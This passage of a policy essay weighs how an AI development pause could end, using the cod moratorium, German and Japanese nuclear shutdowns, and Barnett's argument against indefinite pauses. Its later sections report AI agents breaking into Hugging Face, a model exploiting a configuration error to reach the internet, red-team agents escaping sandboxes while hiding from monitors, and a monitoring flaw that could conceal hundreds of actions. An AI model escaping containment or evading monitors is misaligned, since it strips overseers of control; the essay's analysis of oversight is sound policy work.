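The cod had not recovered after two years, so the closure stayed in force. The government allowed a small inshore fishery in 1999, the year after the payments stopped, then closed it in 2003 because the stock was still in poor condition. It opened another limited inshore fishery in 2006. By 2023, boats were landing around 13,000 tonnes a year under what was still officially a moratorium.

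In 2023 government scientists adopted a new model of the stock that used older data. It lowered the amount of cod needed to leave the "critical" zone, in which fishing should be as low as possible. Under the new threshold, the stock had left that zone years earlier, even though it had recently grown very little. On June 26, 2024, the fisheries minister, Diane Lebouthillier, ended the moratorium and set a quota of 18,000 tonnes. Documents made public later that year showed that her officials had advised against it. The fishing union also objected, because the decision let large offshore trawlers back in.

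The cod fishery was meant to close for two years but stayed closed for almost 32. For most of that time, the government kept it closed because the evidence showed too few fish. The shortage also weakened the pressure to reopen, because boats would have caught little to sell. Idle AI chips could earn money from the first day of a restart, so their owners would push harder for one than the cod fishers could.

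The way the closure ended is more troubling for anyone designing an exit test. The stock passed mainly because scientists had revised the threshold, though the new threshold may well have been scientifically better. The minister then went further than her officials advised. An AI halt could end in the same way if the government revised its definition of adequate safety in month 18, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the revision was an improvement or an excuse to end the halt.

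### Matthew Barnett's case against an indefinite pause

In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett put the chance of a very long AI pause at 10 to 50 percent. He defined such a pause as legal limits that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end. Governments might pass such limits openly, keep extending a temporary pause, or write rules so strict that nobody could comply.

His example of an extended pause is Germany's nuclear moratorium. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government ordered its oldest reactors to shut down for three months. They never restarted, and the country's last reactors closed in April 2023. The reactors were already built and had been earning money. Their owners sued the government, which agreed in 2021 to pay four companies about €2.4 billion. So owners with a large restart surplus can lose, at least when much of the public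 already dislikes the industry, other power plants can replace the output, and no rival gains a decisive advantage by keeping its own reactors on.

Barnett expects an AI pause to be extended by default, for two reasons. If companies must prove that a system is safe, they may fail for decades, because a dangerous AI could hide its intentions even from close examination. A longer pause would also lead to a larger sudden jump in AI ability after a restart, so governments would become more afraid to end it each year.

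He thinks a long pause would eventually require something close to a world government. The price of computing has halved every two to three years. Even if a ban made hardware about ten times as expensive, prices could return to their old level within a decade, and enforcers would then have to watch ever smaller groups. Research on better algorithms needs only small teams, so stopping it could mean policing what people publish. People would also wait longer for any medicines and wealth that AI could bring.

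One critic replied that governments would give up the pause before they accepted totalitarian rule, and that most of the benefit comes from pauses that are not indefinite. Another expected research to continue and regulators to approve particular kinds of AI as experts found them safe. A third, like Nora Belrose, expected foreign competition to force governments to end the pause. Barnett answered that people will always disagree about whether researchers have done enough. He added that he was arguing against a long pause and was unsure about a brief one.

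Some of his critics say that by a pause they mean a worldwide moratorium that lasts until it is safe to proceed, and they accept that this might be never. They would consider an automatic restart a failure.

The argument applies most to an exit test with no deadline and least to a soft pause with a fixed end date, because extending that pause would require a new decision while owners, lenders and host regions all demanded their machines back. A government that fears the pause could end too early or last too long could set the end date to cover all the time it needs and require a new law for any extension. It would then have to allow the restart on that date, even if the legislature wrongly refused an extension.

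### Who decides that the danger has passed

Many calls for a pause do not include an exit test. In June 2026, Anthropic published a report on AI systems that build their own successors and called for a worldwide pause. Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, asks in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* what safety research would have to achieve before development resumed, how well people would need to understand the systems, and who would verify it. Hahn says Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause needs answers to such questions but did not supply them. Similarly, one contributor to *Comments on Manheim’s “What’s in a Pause?”* could not support any concrete proposal because none had clear criteria or the agreement of the people needed to carry it out.

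Hahn concludes that a pause without exit criteria only postpones the problem. That seems too strong for a pause with a fixed end date, because researchers may still use the time well. But without a list of what they should achieve, nobody could tell whether an extension was justified.

A useful exit test would require an observable result, such as three independent teams trying and failing to make the control method break down. That is easier to check than "AI is safe", which is too vague and may be impossible to prove. Running such a test takes computing power, so the judges would have to reserve some of the small amount still available under a soft pause.

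OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are an example of a developer acting as its own judge. After its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it checked its own safeguards. In September, OpenAI promised to slow down or stop whenever it found that continuing would pose an unacceptable risk.

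Later that month, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on October 1, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days and also covered the company's internal use of those models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

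To decide whether it could resume training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company fixed the weaknesses they had used and tightened its network. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out routes that take more skill. OpenAI chose the standard and ran the test itself, and it announced the result on October 23, three weeks after training had resumed.

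Two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, had reviewed an earlier version of part of this system. Each sent one researcher to OpenAI between July 21 and August 11, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They assessed the monitoring system as it stood on July 21, two months before the September pause, and found flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the researchers that it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. They gave the company a 61-page report and published only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information.

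So the review could not establish whether it was safe to resume in October, but it did show that outsiders can find serious problems when a company gives them access. An exit test for a government's halt would need reviewers who examine the final system before the restart, verify the repairs and can publicly refuse to approve it.

Japan set up a judge of this kind after the Fukushima accident, when its reactors went out of service one after another. It created a new nuclear regulator in September 2012, which issued its safety standards in July 2013. The first reactor to meet them restarted in August 2015. By the end of 2024, 14 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident had restarted. The regulator first rejected an application in November 2024, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor.

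The standards were not finished until more than two years after the accident, which is longer than a soft pause is supposed to last. If governments want an exit test for a halt of one or two years, they will need to appoint the judge and write most of the test before the halt begins.

They would also have to decide how often a developer may retake the test. Suppose an unsafe control method has a 5 percent chance of passing by mistake. If its developer can try every month for a year, and the mistakes are independent, the method has a 46 percent chance of passing at least once. Requiring two passes in a row cuts this to less than 3 percent. But if a safe method passes 90 percent of the time, the stricter rule delays its approval by about 1.2 months on average, which would cost the owners of the 40 campuses nearly $10 billion.
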